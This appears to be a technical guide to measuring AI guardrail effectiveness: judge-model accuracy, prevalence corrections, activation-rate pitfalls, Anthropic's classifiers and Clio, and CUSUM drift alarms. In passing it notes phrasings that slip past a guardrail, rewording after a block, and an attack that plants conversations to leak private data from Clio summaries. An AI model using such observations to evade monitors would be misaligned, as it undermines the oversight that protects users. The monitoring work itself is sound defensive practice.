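Kappa, a measure of agreement between reviewers, is 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a test of how models that can call tools respond to harmful requests, compared a judge model with a human reviewer on 83 responses in Portuguese. The two agreed on whether a response was harmful 89 percent of the time. About half the responses were harmful, so chance would have produced agreement of about 50 percent, and kappa was 0.78. Because the sample was small, the 95 percent interval for kappa was wide, from 0.64 to 0.90.

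Having several people review each exchange makes the judgments more accurate. Dobi and colleagues compared single trained reviewers with a majority vote of three, checking both against labels settled by policy specialists. The vote raised both precision and recall by about three percentage points in each of two policy areas. Reviewing every exchange three times costs three times as much, so a small operator might ask for a second opinion only on exchanges that the first reviewer flagged or found doubtful, plus a small random sample of the rest.

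Disagreements are also useful. When the same kind of item keeps turning up in Pinterest's samples as a heavily weighted violation, a specialist decides whether the policy is ambiguous, a new kind of abuse has appeared or the label is wrong. An ambiguous policy needs rewriting, because adding reviewers would make the measurement more precise without settling what counts as a violation.

### Judge models

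Human review at this scale is slow, so operators increasingly use a judge model to apply the rubric. A judge model can label thousands of exchanges in an hour without the lapses that boredom causes in human reviewers, but its mistakes are systematic. If it misapplies a rule, it will do so in every similar exchange, and a larger sample won't average the error away.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, compared automated quality checks with a full human reading of transcripts from an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In a batch of 100 test conversations, people confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as drinks that appeared in the cart without being ordered and confirmations that didn't place the order. The check that decided whether a conversation passed did not fail any of the conversations with these defects.

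The judge model noticed more problems than that result suggests. It wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes described problems with the cart or order confirmation. But its rubric had scores only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it recorded 113 of the 114 problems under brand voice. The final check didn't use those scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed rule. Much of the failure was therefore in the design around the judge. Guardrail operators can address this by giving every rule in the policy its own label and confirming that "violation" labels are counted.

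Zhang and colleagues also found that the checks were worst at catching problems that span several messages. The checks caught some made-up statistics and replies in the wrong language, which are visible in a single message, but almost never caught a final "confirm my order" that referred to a proposal three messages earlier. The pharmacy can still sample single exchanges, but the judge and the human reviewers should see the conversation that preceded each one. They should not see the guardrail's verdict, because it could sway them. Uber hides the verdict from its judge.

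Before relying on a judge, an operator tests it on a gold set, a collection of exchanges with labels that experts have settled. In one of Pinterest's policy areas, recall among leading models ranged from 14 percentage points below a single human reviewer's to 4 points above. A majority vote of three model runs came closer to the human baseline, with precision 3.7 points higher and recall 5 points lower in that area. Pinterest won't launch a measurement until the judge meets a set standard. It then sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers and periodically repeats the gold-set test, since a provider may update the model behind the judge.

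Good gold sets are scarce. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that the lack of high-quality labelled data was a barrier to monitoring, and one said that recording uncertainty is "underappreciated, in fact, ignored". Gold sets also contain a much higher share of violations than real traffic, because otherwise they would have to be enormous to include enough of them. The judge in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* agreed with the human annotator on 92.4 percent of 2,959 labels, but the researchers chose the responses to include enough positive cases and state that the figure doesn't estimate accuracy across all responses.

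### Correcting the judge's count

Two numbers describe a judge's errors: its recall, r, and its false positive rate, f, which is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags by mistake. If the true prevalence is θ, the judge will report:

measured prevalence = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

As with the guardrail itself, even a tiny false positive rate can produce more false flags than correct ones when violations are rare. Suppose a judge has a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, which would be excellent by most standards. The pharmacy's sample of 14,900 passed exchanges contains about 3 missed violations. If the judge flags all 3, it will also flag about 15 harmless exchanges. An operator that counts all 18 flags as violations would estimate 1,200 missed violations in the month, six times the true number.

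Missed violations lower the estimate by at most the share the judge misses, here 10 percent. This is why Pinterest tunes its judge mainly to avoid false positives. For this judge, the two kinds of error cancel at a prevalence of about 1 percent, so it overstates prevalence below that level and understates it above. OpenAI estimates that 0.01 percent of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that prevalence, a classifier with a false positive rate (f) of 0.1 percent would flag ten other messages for every real one. OpenAI says its estimates may change materially as its methods mature.

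If r and f are known, simple algebra recovers the true prevalence. Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan-Gladen correction, since 1978 to interpret imperfect medical tests:

θ = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

With 18 flags in 14,900 exchanges, the measured prevalence is 0.121 percent. Subtracting the assumed false positive rate of 0.1 percent and dividing by 0.899 gives 0.023 percent, or about 230 missed violations in the month, which is close to the true 200. But the measured prevalence and the false positive rate are nearly equal, so a small error in either changes the estimate a lot. If the real false positive rate were 0.08 percent, the estimate would be about 450, and if it were 0.12 percent, about 9. Distinguishing between these rates would require people to check roughly 96,000 harmless exchanges, which is much more work than checking the original 14,900 by hand.

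Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide an interval that includes this second source of error. In the notation used here, with n exchanges labelled by the judge, and with m₀ harmless exchanges and m₁ violations in the human-labelled set, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately:

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)²

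Here q is the measured prevalence. The first term shrinks as the judge labels more exchanges, which costs little, but the other two shrink only as people label more. When θ is tiny, the middle term dominates, so nearly all the human labels should go to harmless exchanges. The pharmacy should check about 85 harmless exchanges for each violation, according to the allocation rule in the same paper. A gold set with equal numbers of each is the natural one to build, but it is badly suited to this purpose.

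Lee and colleagues also compare the correction with using the same number of human labels on a plain random sample, without a judge. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, none of the seven judges they tested did well enough to beat human labels alone, but a judge did on an easier benchmark. For rare violations, their condition for using a judge is roughly that its false positive rate is lower than the prevalence. On the pharmacy's passed exchanges, a judge with 90 percent recall would need a false positive rate below about 1 in 7,000 to be worth using in this way.

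The correction can also produce an impossible negative estimate when the judge flags fewer exchanges than its false positive rate predicts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets such estimates to zero. A zero produced this way means that the measurement was too coarse to detect anything. Zhang and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which their check flagged nothing. The formula then has no flags to scale up, even if the check's recall is known to be low.

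The pharmacy would do better to use the judge to select which exchanges people read. A pharmacist can check the 18 flagged exchanges in less than half an hour and remove the 15 false positives, even if f is unknown. If the pharmacy keeps all text for a few days, it can also run the judge on every passed exchange. The judge would flag about 1,175 in the month. Reading them all would take about 20 hours and find about 180 of the 200 missed violations, whereas spending 250 hours on a random sample would find about three. Dividing the 180 by the judge's recall of 0.9 then gives the full 200.

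That last step depends on the recall figure, which usually comes from violations the operator already knows about. The guardrail caught most of these, and they are probably easier to recognise than the ones it missed. If the judge's recall on missed violations were 50 percent, it would find 100 of 200, and dividing by 0.9 would give an estimate of only 111. Dobi and colleagues worry about a similar mismatch, so they estimate their judge's error rates from human checks on part of the same weighted sample. At the pharmacy's prevalence, even a large check of this kind would contain few violations. Only the random human sample can catch violations that both the guardrail and the judge fail to recognise.

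### Combining human and judge labels

Prediction-powered inference, a newer method, avoids estimating r and f separately. The judge labels a large sample, people label a small random part of the same traffic, and the operator subtracts the judge's average error on that part:

estimate = judge's rate in the large sample − average of (judge's label − human label) in the small sample

Suppose the pharmacy's judge flags 1,175 of the 995,206 passed exchanges, or 0.118 percent. Pharmacists then label a random 5,000 of the passed exchanges, six of which the judge had flagged. They confirm one of the six and find no violations that the judge missed. The judge therefore overcounted by 5 in 5,000, or 0.1 percent. Subtracting this from 0.118 percent gives an estimate of 0.018 percent, or about 180 missed violations. One more false positive among the 5,000 would have made the estimate negative.

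A refined version multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor λ, chosen to minimize the variance. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the best λ. For the pharmacy it is about 0.15, so the judge's labels should get little weight. Using them would narrow the interval by only about 7 percent compared with the 5,000 human labels alone. The gain is much larger when violations are common or the judge makes very few false positives.

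Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples, and their simulations show the same result. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it stays accurate when the share of violations differs between the human-labelled set and the traffic, as long as r and f are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference becomes biased in that situation. An operator whose reviewers label a fresh random sample each month should therefore use prediction-powered inference, while one with only an old gold set full of violations has to use Rogan-Gladen.

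*Lumen-bench* instead groups responses by the judge's label and uses human labels to estimate how much of each group is actually harmful. The judge called about 95 percent of 16,822 responses harmful. Weighting the 83 human labels by group size lowered the estimate to about 83 percent, with an interval from 69 to 93 percent. The interval is wide because a disagreement between a human and the judge in a large group affects the estimate for thousands of responses. Similarly, in the pharmacy example, if a reviewer found one violation among 1,000 exchanges that the judge had called harmless, it would add about 990 violations to the estimate.

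These corrections all assume that the judge makes errors at the same rate on the labelled exchanges as on the others. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests what happens when an evaluator reuses one calibration set for different models. It measures a judge's quality by Youden's J (r − f) and shows that a mismatch in calibration produces an error proportional to 1/J. On biology questions, one judge had a J of about 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In one such comparison, the shared correction confidently ranked the two models in the wrong order.

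An operator makes the equivalent mistake by keeping the old calibration after the provider replaces the model, because the new model's answers may be easier or harder to judge. Fiedler recommends checking J before trusting a corrected estimate. That check is necessary but would not be enough for the pharmacy, whose judge has a J of 0.899 and still can't measure a prevalence of 0.02 percent. When violations are this rare, the operator should also compare f with the prevalence.

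The same combination of labels can also drive an ongoing alarm. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, using a few new human labels in every period to correct the judge.

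## What guardrail activations show and what they miss

The pharmacy would need about 250 hours of pharmacist time to set a useful upper bound on the number of violations it misses. Counting activations takes almost no effort, and the count is up to date within seconds. Operators therefore tend to put the count at the top of the dashboard, where it is easy to mistake for a measure of how many attacks are under way or how well the guardrail works.

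### What moves the activation rate

A guardrail fires on the violations it catches and on the harmless exchanges it stops by mistake, so its activation rate has two parts:

activation rate = recall × prevalence + false-block rate × (1 − prevalence)

The false-block rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the guardrail stops. For the pharmacy, the formula gives an activation rate of 0.90 × 0.002 + 0.003 × 0.998, or 0.4794 percent. The log records only this total, which can change when any of the three unknown numbers behind it changes.

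| What changed | Violations | Caught | Missed | False blocks | Activations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original month) | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 | 2,994 | 4,794 | 37.5% |
| 1,000 more violations of the usual kind | 3,000 | 2,700 | 300 | 2,994 | 5,694 | 47% |
| A lower threshold | 2,000 | 1,900 | 100 | 3,794 | 5,694 | 33% |
| Harmless questions about a new vitamin range, which confuse the guardrail | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 | 3,894 | 5,694 | 32% |
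| 1,000 new violations that all slip through | 3,000 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 2,994 | 4,794 | 37.5% |

Activations rise by the same 900 whether misuse increases, the pharmacy makes its guardrail stricter, or the guardrail starts refusing customers who want vitamins. These cases need quite different responses, and if the pharmacy tightened the threshold, there may be nothing to fix.

The last row shows a more worrying scenario, in which a popular video teaches customers a phrasing that the guardrail doesn't recognise. Missed violations rise from 200 to 1,200 and recall falls from 90 to 60 percent. Because the guardrail doesn't fire on any of the new violations, activations stay at 4,794 and precision is unchanged. The activation rate also stays at 0.479 percent, since the extra exchanges add only a tenth of a percent to the traffic.

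The number of activations can also stay flat because two changes cancel out. If recall fell to 50 percent while false blocks rose by 800, the total would again be 4,794. In this case, reviewing activations would reveal the problem, because precision would drop to 21 percent.

Such a review can't measure recall, however. Multiplying precision by the activation rate gives the rate of caught violations, which equals recall times prevalence. For the pharmacy, this rate is 0.18 percent, which could result from 90 percent recall and 0.2 percent prevalence, 60 percent and 0.3 percent, or 18 percent and 1 percent. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires reviewing a sample of the exchanges that the guardrail passed.

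The activation rate sets an upper limit on false blocks, but not on how many harmful exchanges the guardrail misses. Even if every one of the pharmacy's activations were a mistake, the guardrail would be stopping only about 0.48 percent of harmless exchanges.

### Checking whether activations were right

To measure precision, reviewers judge a random sample of activations against the policy. If a pharmacist reads 400 of the 4,794 activations and finds that 150 were correct, precision is 37.5 percent, give or take about 5 points. At a minute each, the review takes less than seven hours.

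An overall precision figure can hide large differences between rules. Suppose the dosing rule fires 1,000 times, 900 of them correctly, while all the other rules together fire 3,794 times, also 900 of them correctly. Precision is 90 percent for the dosing rule and 24 percent for the others combined. The pharmacy should treat each rule as its own stratum and read every activation of the rules that seldom fire.

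Blocking an input also limits what reviewers can learn, because the model never answers it. If a guardrail blocks a customer's question about how much ibuprofen she can take with her blood thinner, reviewers can't tell whether the model would have given a dangerous number or told her to ask a pharmacist. A count of blocked inputs is therefore closer to a count of attempts than of harms prevented. Output checks can also leave a partial record. In Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers system, the output classifier scored the answer token by token and stopped it as soon as the score crossed a threshold, so the model never generated the rest.

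An operator can get some evidence of what a guardrail prevented by sending a sample of blocked inputs to the same model offline and showing the answers only to reviewers. This requires the stored text and the model and prompt versions originally used, and the model may answer differently each time. The method works poorly for agents, whose next step depends on what their tools return. The operator can get better evidence by running the guardrail in shadow mode, where it records its decisions but blocks nothing, for a small random share of users. Those users then receive whatever the guardrail would have stopped, which may be acceptable for a rule against discussing competitors' prices but not for one against giving dosing advice.

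Another approach is to give one model the same tasks with and without its safeguards. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model under different safeguards. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cybersecurity safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks. The gap measures lost usefulness on one benchmark and probably understates how often the safeguards fired, since the fallback model will have solved some of the tasks it received.

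### Useful breakdowns

A total can stay flat while its parts move a long way. These are the breakdowns that an operator is most likely to need:

| Breakdown | What it can reveal | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | A rule that causes most false blocks, or one that has stopped firing | One exchange can trigger two rules, so the counts may exceed the total |
| Guardrail, model and prompt version | A jump that coincides with a release | During a gradual rollout, each version may serve different users |
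| Language | A language in which the guardrail misses violations | Users of different languages may ask for different things |
| Customer or workload | A legitimate use that the guardrail keeps stopping | One customer's growth can look like a general rise |
| Repeat account | Someone probing the guardrail, or a stolen account | Several people may share an account |
| Action taken | A shift from blocking to masking or rerouting | Shadow-mode activations may be mixed in with enforced ones |
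| Appeal | False blocks that bothered someone | Users can't appeal a reroute they didn't notice |
| Retry after a block | False blocks, and ways past the guardrail | The user may have changed the request, not just the wording |

Low activation counts deserve as much attention as high ones. Suppose the guardrail fires on 12 of the pharmacy's 50,000 Polish exchanges, when the average rate would produce about 240 activations. Polish speakers may ask for forbidden advice less often, but the guardrail more likely works badly in Polish. Nobody would notice the problem from the total, because the missing 228 activations would lower it by less than 5 percent. Reviewing a sample of the Polish exchanges that the guardrail passed would show which explanation is right.

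An average activation rate can also hide a workload that the guardrail makes impossible. At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5 fell back to another model in under 5 percent of sessions on average. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that fallback rates in independent tests varied by benchmark and reached 100 percent on ProgramBench. A customer whose work resembled that benchmark would never have received a response from the model they were paying for.

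Breaking activations down by version helps separate the effects of changes made by the operator or provider from changes in users' behaviour. Montti (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* that Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026 with a new classifier that might produce more false positives. The August update then reduced biology reroutes. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Opus 5 falls back to a weaker model on suspected cybersecurity risks less often than Fable 5 does, so switching from Fable to Opus would probably lower the count too.

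Repeated activations from one account may come from an attacker, but they may also come from a nurse whose ordinary questions resemble violations. In its post on the first Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic suggests watching for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and investigating them more closely. Breaking activations down by customer also helps when attackers steal a legitimate customer's login. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes such cases as hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. If a pharmacy branch that normally sets off the guardrail twice a week does so 80 times in one night, it is worth telephoning the branch, even if the total across all customers looks normal.

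Retries are especially informative because they link an activation to a pass. If a customer is blocked, rewords the question and gets an answer, one of the two decisions was probably wrong. Either the guardrail stopped a harmless question the first time, or it let a violation through the second time. Reviewers will find more missed violations by reading both exchanges together than by reading random passes, although this sample can't be used to estimate the total number. Appeals are much rarer and come mainly from people who thought the block was worth complaining about.

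### Anthropic's production figures

Few companies publish activation rates from real traffic. Anthropic has published two often-quoted rates for its Constitutional Classifiers, and how each rate is defined matters a good deal.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) compared refusals with and without its classifiers on a random sample of 5,000 conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. They enforced a policy on chemical weapons, and violations of it are so rare that most of the extra refusals were probably mistakes. However, the increase also includes any correct refusals.

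Cunningham and colleagues reported the second figure, 0.05 percent, in January 2026. It is the share of queries in Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic that the newer system, running in shadow mode, would have refused from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the post that accompanied their paper, calls this a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it over all queries. If some of the flagged queries were real violations, the false-block rate was lower than 0.05 percent. Because 0.05 percent is only 5 queries in 10,000, even a few real violations per 10,000 would make a large difference.

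Neither figure distinguishes correct refusals from mistaken ones or includes the violations that got through, so neither is an error rate. A classifier that never activated would score zero on both while missing every violation.

The two figures also measure different things. The post describes the fall from 0.38 to 0.05 percent as an 87 percent drop, but the first number is a rise in refusals per conversation under a chemical-weapons policy, and the second is a flag rate per query under a policy that also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues also tested their own implementation of the older design, and its production refusal rate was 0.073 percent. The new system's rate is about a third lower than that, a much smaller improvement than 87 percent.

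The policy can change the false-positive rate a lot. Sharma and colleagues mention a system built by the same method but with different rules, which had a false-positive rate of about 1.74 percent on Claude.ai traffic. The mix of users also matters. The rise in false positives was more noticeable on chemistry questions, so a company that sells a chemistry tutor should expect a rise of more than 0.38 points.

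The reported activation rate also depends on which stage the operator counts. The newer system's probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage. An operator that logged each escalation as an activation would report a rate 110 times as high as one that logged only refusals. Counting by session rather than by exchange also raises the rate. If a guardrail fires independently on 0.5 percent of exchanges, it will fire in about 5 percent of sessions that contain ten exchanges.

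A lower activation rate doesn't necessarily mean a better guardrail, either. In the same comparison, two intermediate designs refused 0.038 and 0.036 percent of production queries, compared with 0.050 percent for the final system. But testers found serious vulnerabilities in them at a higher rate, about 0.009 per thousand attempts compared with 0.005 for the final system. The difference is uncertain because the rates are based on two and five findings for the intermediate designs and one for the final system, but there is no sign that the designs with fewer activations were safer.

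### Grouping conversations to find where guardrails go wrong

The breakdowns above cover only categories that someone thought of beforehand. A pharmacy's dashboard, for example, may not track vitamin questions separately until they cause problems. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to find such categories without defining them in advance.

Clio first has a model extract a few attributes of each conversation, such as its language and the user's task. It converts the task description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar tasks have similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts the conversations into clusters. A model writes a title and summary for each cluster, and Clio arranges the clusters into a hierarchy that analysts can browse. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right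 categories 94 percent of the time. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, so covering the pharmacy's whole month would have cost roughly $490.

Clio protects users' privacy in four ways. A model leaves private details out of the description of each conversation, and again out of the summary of each cluster. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. A model then checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information. For safety work, however, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster size and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts, because catching abusers requires details that Clio otherwise hides.

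To look for classifier errors, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score each conversation in a random sample from 1 to 5 for concern. They then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations flagged by Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. The two generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, many flags and a low concern score suggest over-triggering, while few flags and a high score suggest under-triggering.

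The classifiers often flagged requests for help with the user's own résumé, possibly because résumés are full of personal details and Anthropic's policy bans some kinds of tracking. They also flagged harmless programming questions about security and the combat statistics of creatures in *Dungeons & Dragons*. But they often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material. They flagged 60 percent of conversations in a cluster about writing uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31 percent in a cluster about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

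Those last two percentages don't measure recall, because some conversations in each cluster may have been acceptable. The concern scores also come from a model, and the researchers treated them as correct for this exercise. If the model and the classifiers miss the same problem, their scores will agree and the cluster will look fine. The method is most useful for choosing which conversations reviewers should read, and a pharmacy could use it that way on its 4,794 activations and a sample of its passes.

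Clio can also find abuse that no guardrail on single exchanges could catch. According to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the tool exposed a network of automated accounts in September 2024 that were generating spam to manipulate search engines. The violation was in the coordination between accounts, not in any individual conversation, so even perfect labels on every exchange would have missed it.

Clio is much weaker on rare events. Tamkin and colleagues state that it finds patterns across many conversations and isn't useful for spotting a single case of extreme misuse. It can't prove that something is absent, and its summaries may be wrong or too broad. The pharmacy's 200 missed violations might be scattered across dozens of clusters made up mostly of ordinary questions. Anthropic did not take automatic enforcement action based on clusters alone.

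Clio is now called Anthropic Insights, and outsiders have begun to use it. In August 2026 Anthropic described a pilot in which three research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations. A researcher writes a question, Claude answers it for every conversation, and the researcher sees only the resulting categories and their percentages. The results were sensitive to how the question was worded, and errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. When a study reveals apparent policy violations, Anthropic passes the aggregated data to its safeguards team.

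Anthropic also uses the tool to estimate prevalence. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers 250,000 conversations from a single week and estimates that about 0.002 percent involved requests that broke the company's election policies. That is about five conversations, a count compatible with a true average from about two to twelve. A model that mislabelled one harmless conversation in 50,000 would also produce about five false flags. The figure is good evidence that these violations are rare, but a rise to 0.004 percent the following week would be little evidence that they had become more common.

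Clio's privacy protections are in dispute. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio, tested on synthetic medical chats mixed with real public ones. Knowing only a target's age, sex and one symptom, the attacker planted conversations designed to land in the same cluster as the target's. The cluster's summary then revealed the target's illness in up to 65 percent of cases. An outside audit for Anthropic's pilot found no way to identify users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that it didn't consider an attacker who plants conversations. The attack depends on seeing the summaries, so an operator that keeps them inside a small review team faces less risk than one that publishes them. *Urania* (2025) describes an alternative with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect the output. It achieves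 this partly by releasing only keywords that many conversations share, which would give reviewers less information.

### Activation counts as targets

Activations are easy to count, so managers may be tempted to set targets for them. Suppose the pharmacy's executives are tired of complaints about refusals and offer the guardrail team a bonus for cutting activations by 20 percent, from 4,794 to 3,835.

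The team could reach the target by studying the false blocks and rewriting the rules that cause them. If that removed 959 false blocks and no correct ones, precision would rise to 47 percent and recall would stay at 90 percent. The team could also reach it by raising the threshold, which is much less work and takes an afternoon. The guardrail might then catch 1,400 violations and stop 2,435 harmless exchanges, for the same total of 3,835, but missed violations would triple to 600. The executives would see the same chart in both cases. The team could even reach the target without changing the guardrail, by counting sessions instead of exchanges or by leaving masked messages out of the total.

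Rewarding more activations is no better. A security team that reports "4,794 attacks blocked" has an incentive to lower the threshold, even though 2,994 of those blocks stopped customers who did nothing wrong. It also has an incentive to count an input check and an output check as two activations, or to count the same frustrated customer ten times. The team also loses credit for prevention. If the pharmacy adds a button that connects customers to a human pharmacist, fewer will ask the assistant for dosing advice, and activations will fall because the service has improved.

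Guardrail activations are a poor basis for bonuses because neither a rise nor a fall is good in itself. Paying people to change the number of activations also makes it less useful for diagnosis, since a fall may reflect efforts to earn the bonus as well as a change in prevalence, recall or false blocks.

Limits on activations do make sense on a fixed set of harmless messages, where every activation is a mistake and the activation rate therefore equals the false-block rate. Sharma and colleagues did roughly this when they chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreak attempts while keeping false positives under set limits on WildChat and on OR-Bench, a test of needless refusals. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated several of their classifiers to fire on 0.1 percent of WildChat. A low activation rate in production therefore partly reflects the thresholds the developers chose, and they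 tested separately what the classifiers still caught.

For live traffic, the pharmacy could set goals for measured precision and for the number of missed violations found in a random sample of fixed size. These goals can be gamed too, most easily by labeling doubtful cases in the team's favor, so the people who label the exchanges should not report to the team that earns the bonus. The activation count can stay on the dashboard without a target.

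## How a change in traffic or effectiveness is detected

The pharmacy's activation count can stay flat while missed violations rise sixfold. A monthly review of passed exchanges might reveal the rise, but only after customers had been getting dangerous answers for weeks. Operators need an alarm that goes off within days, and then need to work out what kind of change triggered it.

### Four kinds of change

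*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists several possible sources of drift in a deployed language model besides its users: the model, the retrieval system, the tools, user feedback and the refusal policy. For a guardrail, four kinds of change matter most, and each affects different signals.

| What changes | Example at the pharmacy | What moves | What can stay flat |
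|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks what | Flu season brings many questions about children's medicines | Topics, guardrail scores, often the activation rate | Replies to a fixed set of test prompts |
| Attacks | A video spreads a phrasing that the guardrail doesn't recognise | Violations found among passed exchanges, retries after a block | Activation rate and precision |
| Model or tools | The provider releases a new model, or the leaflet search returns outdated leaflets | Version fields in the log, replies to the test prompts, activations of the output check | Activations of the input check |
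| Policy | The assistant may now quote a leaflet's maximum dose | The policy version, the labels that reviewers give | Traffic, and guardrail scores until someone updates the guardrail |

Attacks are the hardest of these to notice, because the signals that are easiest to collect may not change. A change in who uses the system or what they ask may be harmless. For example, flu season will raise the activation count by bringing more questions about children's medicines, but nothing needs fixing if the guardrail handles those questions as well as it handles the rest.

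Test prompts help separate changes in the model from changes in the customers. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes keeping the distribution of a model's responses under set conditions as a reference, then measuring how far later responses differ from it. The pharmacy could send the same 200 questions several times each week and compare the answers with those from launch. Because the questions are the same, customers can't have caused any difference. The framework also allows comparison with the previous period, but a model that shifts slightly every week could pass that test for a year while moving far from its original behavior.

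A policy change can suddenly change the violation count without any change in behaviour. Reviewers can measure this effect by labelling one old sample under both versions of the policy. If the sample contains 12 violations under the old version and 7 under the new one, a similar fall in the next month's count doesn't mean the guardrail has improved.

### Adding up small excesses

Suppose the pharmacy runs its judge model on every passed exchange, and a pharmacist reads a random two-thirds of those it flags. She reads about 26 exchanges a day and confirms an average of four as violations. How many would she have to confirm before the pharmacy should worry?

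The simplest rule sets a limit on each day's count. On a Shewhart chart, a standard tool in factories, the limits usually lie three standard deviations from the average, according to SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a page of documentation for statistical software. For rare events that occur independently, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the average, so the pharmacy's average of 4 gives an upper limit of 4 + 3 × 2 = 10. This rule detects a sudden large increase, but because it checks each day separately, a run of moderately high counts within the limit never triggers it.

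The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, carries the excess forward from one day to the next:

new sum = max(0, old sum + today's count − baseline − allowance)

The alarm goes off when the sum passes a threshold. With a baseline of 4, an allowance of 1 and a threshold of 8, four days might look like this:

| Day | Confirmed violations | Count minus 5 | Sum |
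|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 9 (alarm) |

No single day passes the limit of 10, but the days together trigger the alarm on day four. The last day the sum was zero also gives a rough date for the change. Here the rise seems to have begun on day two, so staff would first look at what the pharmacy or its provider released around then.

The allowance makes the sum shrink on ordinary days, so that chance excesses don't pile up. The sum also stops at zero, because a quiet month would otherwise push it far below zero, and the excesses from an attack would first have to bring it back up.

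The right allowance depends on the size of the rise that the operator wants to catch. *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* gives the usual formula for the amount to subtract each day, where λ₀ is the normal average and λ₁ is the average after the change:

amount to subtract = (λ₁ − λ₀) / log(λ₁ / λ₀)

For a rise from 4 to 6, the formula gives 2 / log(1.5), or about 4.93. The pharmacy subtracts 5, so its chart is close to the best one for detecting this 50% rise in violations.

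CUSUM can also track a supplier. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) applies it to companies that host open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An accuracy test first screens the companies, and CUSUM then detects when one that passed gets worse. The loss of safety depends on how quickly the alarm goes off, not on how long the company's service stays bad.

### False alarms and delay

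A lower threshold catches changes sooner and produces more false alarms. The usual measure is the average run length, the average number of samples before an alarm. SAS describes choosing the allowance and threshold so that this number is long when nothing has changed and short after a shift. If the pharmacy's violations occur independently at a steady rate, the rules compare roughly as follows:

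| Rule | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to an alarm if violations rise to 6 a day | If they rise to 8 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day above 10 | 350 days | 23 days | 5 days |
| CUSUM, threshold 8 | 270 days | 9 days | under 4 days |
| CUSUM, threshold 12 | over 4 years | 13 days | 5 days |

The gain over the single-day limit is largest for the smaller rise. In this table, raising the threshold from 8 to 12 adds four days of delay but also several years without a false alarm. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on the harm a missed violation can do. Four more days of unsafe dosing advice could be far worse than an unnecessary investigation every nine months.

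These run lengths depend heavily on the baseline, which the operator can only estimate. If the true average were 4.5 a day instead of 4, the chart with a threshold of 8 would give a false alarm about every two months. The baseline may also vary, for example by season or day of the week. *Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data* compares charts designed to give one false alarm per 400 normal observations. In some of its simulations, a standard chart gave one about every 270 observations, while a chart that adjusted for known risk factors stayed close to 400. The pharmacy could use a higher baseline in flu season.

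An ordinary significance test is a poor substitute for any of these rules. A test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm on each run. Daily runs on new data for a month have a 79 percent chance of producing at least one. An operator that tests 20 guardrail rules separately each day should expect an average of one false alarm a day. Pooling all the data collected so far doesn't solve the problem, because an ordinary test repeated indefinitely will eventually come out significant even if nothing has changed.

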